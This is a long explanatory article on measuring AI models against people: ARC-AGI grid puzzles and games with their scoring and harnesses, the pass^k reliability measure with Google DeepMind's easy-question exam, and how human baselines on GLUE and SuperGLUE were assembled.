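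None of these studies measured the excess drop for a current frontier model. The studies in which people solved the altered items used GPT-4 or older models, and even Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are now at least a year old. For models of that generation, the best estimate is a loss of 0 to 6 points when a question is reworded but easy to read. For damaged text, the loss is up to about 9 points, though people would also lose some unknown share of those points.

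## Puzzles that need no special knowledge: the ARC-AGI series

The altered questions in these studies were all based on material the models had seen many times, such as school mathematics. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed using tasks that nobody has seen before. He argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a test should not reward skills the system has already practised. A program that beats everyone at Go after millions of practice games may still be very slow to learn a different game.

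Chollet's test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. All three rely only on core knowledge, a term from psychology for the basic grasp of objects, number and space that people share regardless of education. The tasks require no vocabulary or facts about the world, so a model that fails them probably isn't failing for lack of information.

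### A puzzle made of coloured squares

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours. Here is a much smaller invented task, with a digit for each colour, 0 for the background and a slash between rows:

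| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 3 0 |
| Example 2 | 6 0 0 / 0 0 2 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 6 0 2 |
| Test | 0 0 4 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 7 | ? |

In both examples, the coloured squares fall to the bottom. In the test grid, the 4 would land on the 7, which neither example covers. Most people would rest the 4 on top of the 7 and answer 0 0 0 / 0 0 4 / 0 0 7, because they have the core knowledge that solid objects don't pass through each other. A random guess is very unlikely to be right, since even a 3×3 grid can be coloured in a billion ways.

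Real tasks use similar rules. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) mentions completing a pattern and removing everything except the largest structure. Every task has its own rule, and official scores come from unpublished tasks, so a model can't succeed by recalling the answers.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules more complex. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out what a shape stands for. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The report comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

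### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100% of its tasks. For ARC-AGI-1, the claim rests on two people who tried the private test tasks. They scored 97% and 98%, and at least one of them solved each task (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

Ordinary crowdworkers did much worse. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an independent study of 1,729 crowdworkers, who averaged 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the public evaluation tasks. Ten workers tried each task, and for 99% of the evaluation tasks, at least one of the ten succeeded. The human score therefore depends on whether we measure the average worker's accuracy or count every task that anyone solved.

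More than 400 untrained members of the public tried the candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize kept a task only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. The average participant scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025).

A rule like this makes 100% almost inevitable. Suppose ten people try a task and each has a 60% chance of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is

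$$1 - 0.4^{10} - 10 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^{9} \approx 0.998$$

Even if each person had only a 30% chance of solving a task, 85% of tasks would pass. The makers then drop or revise the rest, which brings the figure to 100%. This is a good check that no task is broken or impossible, and many of the altered tests lacked one. But the 100% figure isn't a human baseline, because a model that scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2 would have matched the average participant.

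### How models caught up on the grids

In 2020, the winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 competition, a system scored 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on each new task's examples before it answers. Late that year, OpenAI's o1 and o3 made large gains by reasoning at length before answering.

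ARC-AGI-2 at first restored the gap: o3 scored 3% in April 2025. ARC Prize reported that by December, the best commercial model had scored 37.6%, and a system that had a model repeatedly refine its answers had reached 54%. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The yearly competition is a harder setting because entrants' systems must run without internet access and within a tight computing budget. The winner scored 24% in 2025. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25% and that four teams had passed the 85% target. Chen's team confirmed the result in a press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. No one had won the grand prize before. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2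 Competition*, the top score in this final year would have won it even without reaching the original 85% target.

It is less clear what the models had learned. The ARC Prize team believes that frontier models have trained, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A developer can repeatedly have a model invent and solve grid tasks, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of such tasks, the model will have practised something similar to any "new" puzzle.

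Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only arrays of digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those digits. The model must have learned the format somewhere, though this doesn't show that it had seen the private tasks or that practice accounts for its score.

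Researchers at Cognizant trained a model with only 75 million parameters from scratch on ARC data, and it solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. It scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2 and can't do anything except ARC puzzles, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require a general ability to learn new things. Keeping the test tasks secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on similar tasks.

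### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. The model's prompt says only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

The player must therefore experiment. In an invented example, one key moves a blue block, the block can push grey squares, and the level ends when a grey square covers a hollow one. A person might discover the first two facts in a few moves and guess the third from how the hollow square looks. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine such discoveries.

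The designers allowed no letters, digits, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid resemblances to existing video games. They also checked that random key presses would solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They published only 25 games to make targeted practice less useful. The other 110 are harder and use mostly different mechanics. Official scores for commercial models come from a semi-private set of 55 of these, and the competition uses the remaining 55.

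The games are turn-based, so slow reactions don't matter. A player can think for as long as it likes, and only moves count.

### Scoring by the number of moves

A model earns credit for each level it completes, based on how many moves it needed compared with a person. At launch, the rule for one level was

$$S = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $h$ is the number of moves by the human reference player and $a$ is the number by the model. If the person needed 10 moves and the model 20, the score is $(10/20)^2$, or 25%. If the model needed 100 moves, it is 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing.

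Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that finishes only the first three levels, taking twice as many moves as the person on each, earns 0.25 per level. Its score for the game is $(1+2+3) \times 0.25 / 15$, or 10%. A reader who sees that score would probably guess that the model completed far fewer than three-fifths of the levels.

The reference player on each level was originally the second best of about ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records a change on 14 April to the median of the players who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two when the number of players is even. ARC Prize also raised the cap on a level's score from 1 to 1.15, so one poor level no longer rules out a perfect total. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level, an unlucky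 early choice could put the lowest number of moves out of reach. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

The higher cap slightly changes the meaning of a perfect score. ARC Prize describes 100% as matching the human reference on every level, but a model can now fall short on one level and make up for it on others. In a five-level game, a model that reached the cap on the first four levels could use almost 20% more moves than the person on the last level and still score 100%.

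### How people did on the games

ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. Participants got no instructions and one attempt per game, with a limit of 30 minutes. 486 people tried 414 candidate games. A game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level.

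As with the grids, "100%" means only that some people finished each game. ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games vary widely. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Adding up the results gives 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. The private games, which are used for models' official scores, are harder.

A typical player's score under the official rule would be far below 100%. A player who fails only the last of six levels can score at most 71% for that game. Even if all the players had been perfectly efficient on every level they completed, their average over these 342 attempts would have been below 90%. The newsletter writer Alberto states in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%, which can't be true of this group.

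At launch, ARC Prize compared 100% for humans with less than 1% for models, but these figures measure different things. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people could finish, while the models' figure is one player's efficiency, squared and averaged.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls this "basically p-hacking" and argues that the scoring guarantees a high human result, punishes anything slightly below it and hides performance above it. There is something to this. Under the original rule, a person who needed 15 moves where the second-best player needed 10 would have scored 44% on that level. But the score still distinguishes between degrees of inefficiency, so it isn't as close to a pass-or-fail measure as momom2 suggests.

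In a reply on Hacker News, Chollet defended the formula as a way to discount brute-force search and reward progress beyond the tutorial levels. He pointed out that it resembles a standard measure in robot navigation. He stressed that the players were ordinary people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, while other benchmarks often use experts with doctorates. He wrote that between two and eight of the ten players finished each game, usually five or more.

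That resolves the suspicion that the testers were an elite group, but the average person's score on the private games under the same rule is still missing.

Still, the formula can't be the main reason models scored so low. ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times as many moves as the human reference on a level. A model that finished every level just inside that limit would get $(1/5)^2$, or 4%, so a total below 1% means that a model didn't finish most levels. In a six-level game, completing only the tutorial, as efficiently as the reference player, is worth 4.8%, so these models often struggled even with the tutorial.

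### From under 1% to 81% in nine months

The table gives ARC-AGI-3 scores under two conditions. In the middle column, a model keeps from one move to the next only what it has written down. In the last column, it also keeps its earlier reasoning.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Keeps only its written output | Also keeps its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
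| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's figure) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from an account of ARC Prize's results by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported in May that ARC Prize had examined 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and traced their scores, still below 1%, to three recurring kinds of reasoning error. Two months later, Claude Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as the human reference. It sometimes translated a game into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. GPT-6 Astra went further and invented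 its own shorthand for each game's rules, which it used to track the situation and plan its moves.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice on similar games. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his own private set of puzzle games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same genre. Witness is one small benchmark, though, and results on it can't show what Anthropic's training data contained.

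Purpose-built systems also did well in this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Chen's team was 1.4 points behind. Tufa Labs had also won a summer 2025 preview with 12.58%, using a small network that learned which key presses would change the screen. The preview used only three hidden games, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with this year's.

### What the harness changes

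To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that shows it each new screen, passes on its chosen move and stores what it will need later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organization now publishes results with two harnesses.

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it keeps. Current models reason at length before they answer, and this reasoning is lost after each move unless the model puts it in the notes. If a model works out that red squares are fatal but doesn't write this down, it may have to work it out again. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own software to preserve the reasoning, and compresses the record when it gets too long.

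Astra's results at different reasoning settings show how much this matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning raised the score by 24 points with the standard harness and made almost no difference with the adapter. One explanation is that the model loses information with the standard harness but not with the adapter, and can reconstruct it by reasoning more before each move. More reasoning also cost less overall, because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

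*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the difference to the software, but its headline goes too far. According to ARC Prize, the adapter preserves the model's own reasoning, so the model can use conclusions it reached by itself, and adds no strategy for the games. The adapter matters a great deal, but so does the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% in OpenAI's test with its reasoning preserved.

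Chollet makes a similar distinction. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that developers offer to all customers. The Decoder reads this as an admission that the official 7.8% score had put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage.

The standard harness treats every developer's model alike, and it tests the useful skill of deciding what to write down. But the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts from earlier moves.

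ARC Prize concludes that hand-made harnesses work on games their builders know and fail on unfamiliar ones. It hired researchers to build harnesses while they had access to only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it.

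These two games illustrate that conclusion poorly because neither was among the three that the researchers had been given. They also differed greatly in difficulty for people, with half of the human players finishing tr87 and only one in seven finishing bp35. The result still shows that a harness can help enormously on one game and not at all on another, and that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and choose sensible moves in at least one game where its official score was zero.

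High scores on the public games mean little for the same reason. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several systems at 99% or 100%, including one that writes a program simulating each game's rules and uses it to plan. The systems' developers could study the 25 public games in advance. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves.

### How much of the early collapse was real?

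In March, it was reasonable to say that frontier models, as ARC Prize ran them, could barely play games that many untrained people finish in under ten minutes. The broader claim that the models could not explore and learn was less certain. The official test gave them little help remembering what they had worked out, and the Duke result suggests that this lack of help was a large part of the problem in some games.

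But memory can't account for all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% in March and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in December, and neither kept its reasoning between moves. Most of that rise must come from better models or from more practice at this kind of game. Opus 4.6 also failed completely on bp35, even with a harness that could search its whole history.

Running the March models on the private games with their reasoning preserved would separate the causes directly. If Opus 4.6 scored 30%, the test conditions would explain most of the original gap, whereas a score of 2% would suggest that ARC Prize's first interpretation was about right. GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 7.8% to 38.3% suggests that the effect of test conditions can be large, though OpenAI produced the higher score itself and Sol was already a much stronger model.

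The near-perfect scores also need qualifying, because ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting moves and ignores the thinking between them. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The human players received about $130 per session and tried about nine games each, or roughly $14 per game before bonuses.

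## Easy questions asked repeatedly

Benchmarks usually count one answer per question, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time. It computes a probability for each possible next token and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities, so a correct answer may be partly luck. Inconsistent answers are a serious problem when other software acts on whatever the model returns, but a minor one for a programmer who can run the model's code, see that it fails and ask again.

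### Right once and right every time

In programming, automatic tests can pick out an attempt that works, so researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Yao and colleagues argued in *τ-bench* (2024) that jobs such as customer service need a stricter measure. They proposed pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. If a model succeeds on $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimates for that task are

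$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $n$.

Suppose a model answers a question six times and gets five right. Its single-try accuracy is 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts. All 15 include a right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Only 5 of them leave out the wrong attempt, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

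Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power is simpler but gives results that are too high on average. A model with a 50% chance of success per attempt has a 6% chance of succeeding four times out of four. If testers ran it six times, the simpler method would give 13% on average, while Yao and colleagues' formula would give the correct 6%. With six attempts, the formula can produce only 100%, 33%, 7% or 0% for any one question, so a useful score needs many questions.

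Two models with the same accuracy can have very different pass^k scores. If one model always misses the same 5% of questions, its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 95%. If another has a 5% chance of getting each question wrong, its pass@4 is almost 100% and its pass^4 is 81%.

Real models fall between these extremes. *E-Bench* (2026), published in July, tests agents that use several tools in sequence to make changes in software products, with no partial credit. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the best average over three runs, 73.8%. It solved 58.8% of the tasks in all three runs, 28.8% in only one or two, and 12.4% in none. About half of its failures were on tasks it solved in another run. GPT-5.5 solved 25% of the tasks in some runs but not others. Newer versions have replaced both models, and these tasks may not be easy for people either.

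Repeating a test can also show whether a difference between two models is real. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models mechanics problems, including 30 that a changed value or assumption had made impossible. In two comparisons, a newer version of a model rejected more of the impossible problems than an older version. When Yang and Wang retested the models, only one of the two differences reappeared.

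### How Google DeepMind chose the questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of pass^k to questions that most people find easy. The benchmark, released on 24 November, has 544 questions, some with pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

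The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, started from widely shared social-media posts about models making elementary mistakes. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 questions, but many questions tested several skills at once, which made failures hard to interpret. So they divided the material into 23 narrower skills and wrote new questions, called seeds, that each tested only one.

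Reviewers kept a seed only if it met three criteria. The task and the mistake had to be easy to explain. People had to be able to solve the task with common sense or by looking, without expert knowledge. The seed also needed "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in a model known for much harder work.

Models also had to have answered each seed wrongly at least once in 20 attempts. In May and June 2026, the researchers put each candidate four times to each of five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In all, 321 seeds met every requirement.

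The final exam has 136 families of four questions, covering 20 of the skills. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as a seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. It also reports that at least three of four human raters answered every seed in the final set correctly. To limit contamination, the researchers published only 112 of the questions and kept the other 432 private.

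The criteria are good for finding mistakes that would surprise a user. But they don't produce a representative sample of what people ask, so a score on the exam doesn't measure how often a model fails at everyday questions.

### Sixteen answers, all correct

Kelly and colleagues count a model as reliable when it solves a task both on repeated runs and in closely related variants. Their main measure, family pass^4, is the chance that it gets all four attempts right on all four questions in a family, or 16 right answers out of 16. As Faisal reports, the researchers asked each question six times, without web search or code. A natural estimate for one family is then

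$$\text{family pass}^4 = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

where $c_j$ is the number of right answers to question $j$. One slip in the 24 answers lowers the estimate to 33%, and two slips on different questions lower it to 11%.

The researchers tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of single tries right and solved every family at least once, but their average family pass^4 was 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on family pass^4. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

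The low scores look worse than they are, because a model has to get all 16 answers right. A model that got 90% of its answers right, with unrelated mistakes, would score 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%. For the same reason, Rojas (2026) warns in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could still fail most multi-step tasks. At 97% accuracy per step, a model would fail most tasks of 23 or more steps, if the steps were equally risky and it never noticed a mistake.

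But the best models' mistakes were spread less evenly. The table shows how different patterns of mistakes would affect a model with Astra's single-try accuracy.

| Where the 2.2% of wrong answers fall | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|
| Unrelated slips, equally likely on every question | 70% |
| One question always wrong in each affected family | 91% |
| All four questions always wrong in each affected family | 98% |
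| Astra's actual result | 92.4% |

Astra averaged 0.35 wrong answers per family of 16, but only 7.6% of families had any wrong answers. The families it failed therefore had an average of 4.6 wrong answers each, whereas isolated random slips would have produced only slightly more than one. The simplest explanation is that Astra kept missing the same question, though other mixtures of errors could also average 4.6. Its family score therefore probably reflects a few questions that are hard for it more than a general tendency to make careless errors.

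A faulty question would produce the same pattern. If 2% of the official answers were wrong, and each was in a different family, a perfect model would lose 8% of the families. Ambiguity could have a similar effect. In the coffee question, for example, a model might include a mug in the middle distance on one attempt and leave it out on the next. The human ratings protect the seeds against crude faults, which is more than many benchmarks offer. Of 26 other benchmarks compared in *ShellBench* (2026), only seven report that at least two people checked every task. But the ratings that Faisal describes cover the seeds, so it would be worth having people check any variant that the best models always miss.

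The exact ranking is also uncertain. Answers within a family tend to go wrong together, so the researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families. With 136 families, the 95% margin on Astra's score could be as large as 4.5 points either way.

### Mistakes in reading pictures

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. According to Rojas, the two largest groups of errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

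The mistakes are concentrated on questions with pictures partly because 316 of the exam's 544 questions include one. But even if all the other mistakes were on text questions, the error rate would still be about twice as high with a picture as without one.

Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This may be because a model can check a sum or a list of letters by working through it again, but if it has misread a picture, further reasoning starts from the same misreading.

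If a model has an independent 83% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, a user can raise that to about 96% by asking five times and taking the majority answer. Asking again doesn't help if the model misreads the picture in the same way every time.

### Why there was no collapse on single tries

The best models got nearly everything right on a single try, even though every seed had been selected because some model had failed it a few months earlier.

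One reason is that the rule was easy to satisfy. If all five models answered a question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 attempts would be 64%. A question could also qualify because of one weak model. If Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and faster model, answered a question correctly half the time and the other four always did, the question would qualify 94% of the time. Adversarial NLI, by contrast, kept questions that a particular model had just got wrong, then tested that model on them again.

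Progress since June is the other likely reason for the high scores. The leading models on the exam are newer than the five used to select the seeds, and Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the past six months. It gives no figures, so we can't tell how much this progress contributed to the scores.

The other three questions in each family are a fairer test of the models used for selection, because only the seed questions had to be ones a model got wrong. If GPT-5.5 scored about 97% on those other questions, they were probably never hard for a strong model. A much lower score would suggest that models have really improved since the spring.

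In either case, the exam suggests that current frontier models still have a few weak spots, mostly in vision, which are easy to overlook when the average score is 97%. It is poor evidence that these models collapse on easy questions.

### Would people pass?

The human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal. Four people answered each of the 136 seeds, so this average corresponds to 494 right answers out of 544. Since no seed had more than one wrong answer, the 50 wrong answers must have been on 50 different seeds, and all four raters must have got the other 86 right.

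The top five models' single-try scores are therefore higher than the average rater's. The comparison is imperfect because the models' scores also cover the variants. However, the selection favoured people, because a seed was included only if some model had failed it and most raters had answered it correctly. A majority vote of the four raters would have been right on every seed, much as some group of people can solve every ARC-AGI task.

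Kelly and colleagues also ask how models' errors relate to how hard people find the questions. The ratings allow only a rough comparison, because either three or four raters answered each seed correctly, and one wrong answer could be due to a moment's inattention. If models mostly failed on the 50 seeds that a rater had missed, cluttered pictures or unclear wording might be the cause. Failures on the other 86 would be better evidence of a weakness specific to models.

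We can't tell from the raters' average how many people could give 16 right answers out of 16, because it comes from single attempts. We can work out a range if we assume that the variants are as hard for people as the seeds. If a typical rater's mistakes were unrelated, the chance of 16 right answers would be 0.908¹⁶, or 21%, about the same as the weakest model's score. If the mistakes were all concentrated in a few families, the chance could be as high as 91%, but no higher, since nobody can get all 16 right more often than they get one right. Astra's 92.4% is slightly above that upper limit, though within the margin of error.

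So people would very probably lose points too, and the best model may already be more consistent than the average rater. But a careful person with time to check each answer might do much better than these raters.

Measuring this directly would be awkward because a model starts each attempt with no memory of the others, while a person who sees the same picture four times in an afternoon will remember the earlier answer and repeat it. Researchers could mix the four variants with other questions and ask the same people to return some weeks later.

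## How human performance is measured

The human score on a test depends on who takes it, how much training, pay and time they get, and how researchers combine their answers into one number. Each of these choices can change the score by several points, which is often as much as the gap between people and the best model.

### One set of answers, several scores

Suppose five people answer 100 questions with two options each. Everyone has an 80% chance of getting any question right, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right when at least three of the five are right, which has a probability of

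$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94$$

The same 500 answers therefore support at least four human scores:

| Way of combining the answers | Human score |
|---|---|
| Average person | 80% |
| Best of the five people (by luck, since all are equally able) | about 85% |
| Majority vote | 94% |
| Questions that at least one person gets right | almost 100% |

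A model that scored 88% would beat every person in the group and lose to their vote.

The 94% depends heavily on the assumption that people's mistakes are independent, because voting removes careless slips but not mistakes that people share. If all five people miss the same 20 questions, the vote scores 80%, the same as the average person. A vote can even do worse than the average. Suppose everyone gets 70 of the questions right but has a one-in-three chance on each of the other 30, which are misleading. The average is still 80%, but the majority is right on only 21% of the misleading questions, so the vote scores 76%.

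In *Rapidata vs. Prolific* (Teikari, 2026), Rapidata, which collects answers from people using phone apps, gave them 300 easy questions that asked which of two pictures matched a line of text. Single answers were right 91.6% of the time, and a majority vote of nine was right 99.9% of the time. The majority vote would have been right only slightly more often if the mistakes had been independent, so most of them were probably slips. People recruited through Prolific, which pays by the hour, got 98.0% of single answers right on the same questions. The recruitment method therefore changed the average by more than six points. Rapidata ran this comparison itself, though its own crowd scored lower.

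### Twenty examples and a short set of instructions

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured people on all nine GLUE tasks in the same way. Crowdworkers read brief instructions and tried 20 practice examples per task, with the answers available. Only those who got at least 65% right could continue. Five workers, paid about $17 an hour, then labelled each of 500 test items per task (145 for the smallest task), and the researchers took the majority vote.

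People scored 87.1 overall. The best model at the time, BigBird, scored 83.9, and BERT scored 80.5. Nangia and Bowman call their human estimate conservative because the workers had so little training.

The lack of training mattered most on the task of judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. People's F1 score was 59.5 and BERT's was 72.1. But BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled examples, and the researchers had struggled to write short instructions that matched the labels. When they fine-tuned BERT on only 500 examples, its score fell to 51.2. BERT's lead seems to have come largely from learning what counts as a "duplicate" in this dataset.

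The researchers also compared scores on only the items where all five workers agreed, to reduce the effect of unclear instructions. People scored 93.7 on these and BERT scored 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Some of that growth must come from the selection, since choosing items by human agreement removes many that people get wrong.

Human scores also depend on who takes the test. On a task about whether sentences are grammatical, the crowdworkers scored 66.4 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the official answers. Linguistics doctoral students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. BigBird scored 65.4, one point below the crowdworkers and about six below the doctoral students.

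### Claims of superhuman performance

By 2023, the human baseline had dropped to 23rd place on the GLUE leaderboard and 8th on the leaderboard for its harder successor, SuperGLUE. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines where those human scores came from and finds that they were often not comparable with the models' scores or with each other.

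On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered a small sample of the test while models answered all of it. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the sample was 100 questions, or 3% of the test. People scored 89.0% and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the human score alone is about 6 points either way, so the 3.4-point difference can't show that the system was better.

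For six of its ten tasks, *SuperGLUE* (2019) hired workers at $23.75 an hour, trained them, and kept only those who did at least as well as the median worker during practice. It scored the majority vote of five workers. The other four scores came from earlier papers. In one, workers earned about $3.60 an hour. In another, which did not state the pay, even a majority vote had an error rate of 18.2%. A third averaged individual scores without a vote. The leaderboard lists all ten scores in one row, labelled as the human baseline.

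Some of the official answers were also wrong. According to one BoolQ passage, shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". Another item, on what affects a moving object's motion, has "mass of the object" marked as correct and "the object's mass" as incorrect. A careful reader loses points on such items, while a system trained on thousands of examples from the same source may learn patterns that happen to predict the faulty answers.

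Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability. They add that, without properly run comparisons, nobody could claim that people were still better either. They recommend that researchers publish each person's answers so that readers can calculate the average, the vote, and the best and worst scores.

Bean and colleagues found that most benchmarks have no human score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which draws on work by Wei and colleagues (2025) on the design of human comparisons, argues that where readers would expect a human baseline, they need one to fully interpret a claim about a model's ability, though a baseline alone isn't enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify any summary of human scores that is neither an average nor the same measure they used for the model. If no people took the test, it asks developers to explain why.

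Small human baselines are still common. For *PILAPS* (2026), a November benchmark of irony, humour and indirect speech, 20 student volunteers each answered 60 questions in their native language, English or Mandarin. They were told to go with their first, natural interpretation and not to overthink. This makes sense for a test of everyday understanding, but the score reflects students' quick answers. A model that reasons at length before answering works under different conditions.

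### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) told him to walk. The sensible answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, then ran the question more systematically for Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times:

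| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

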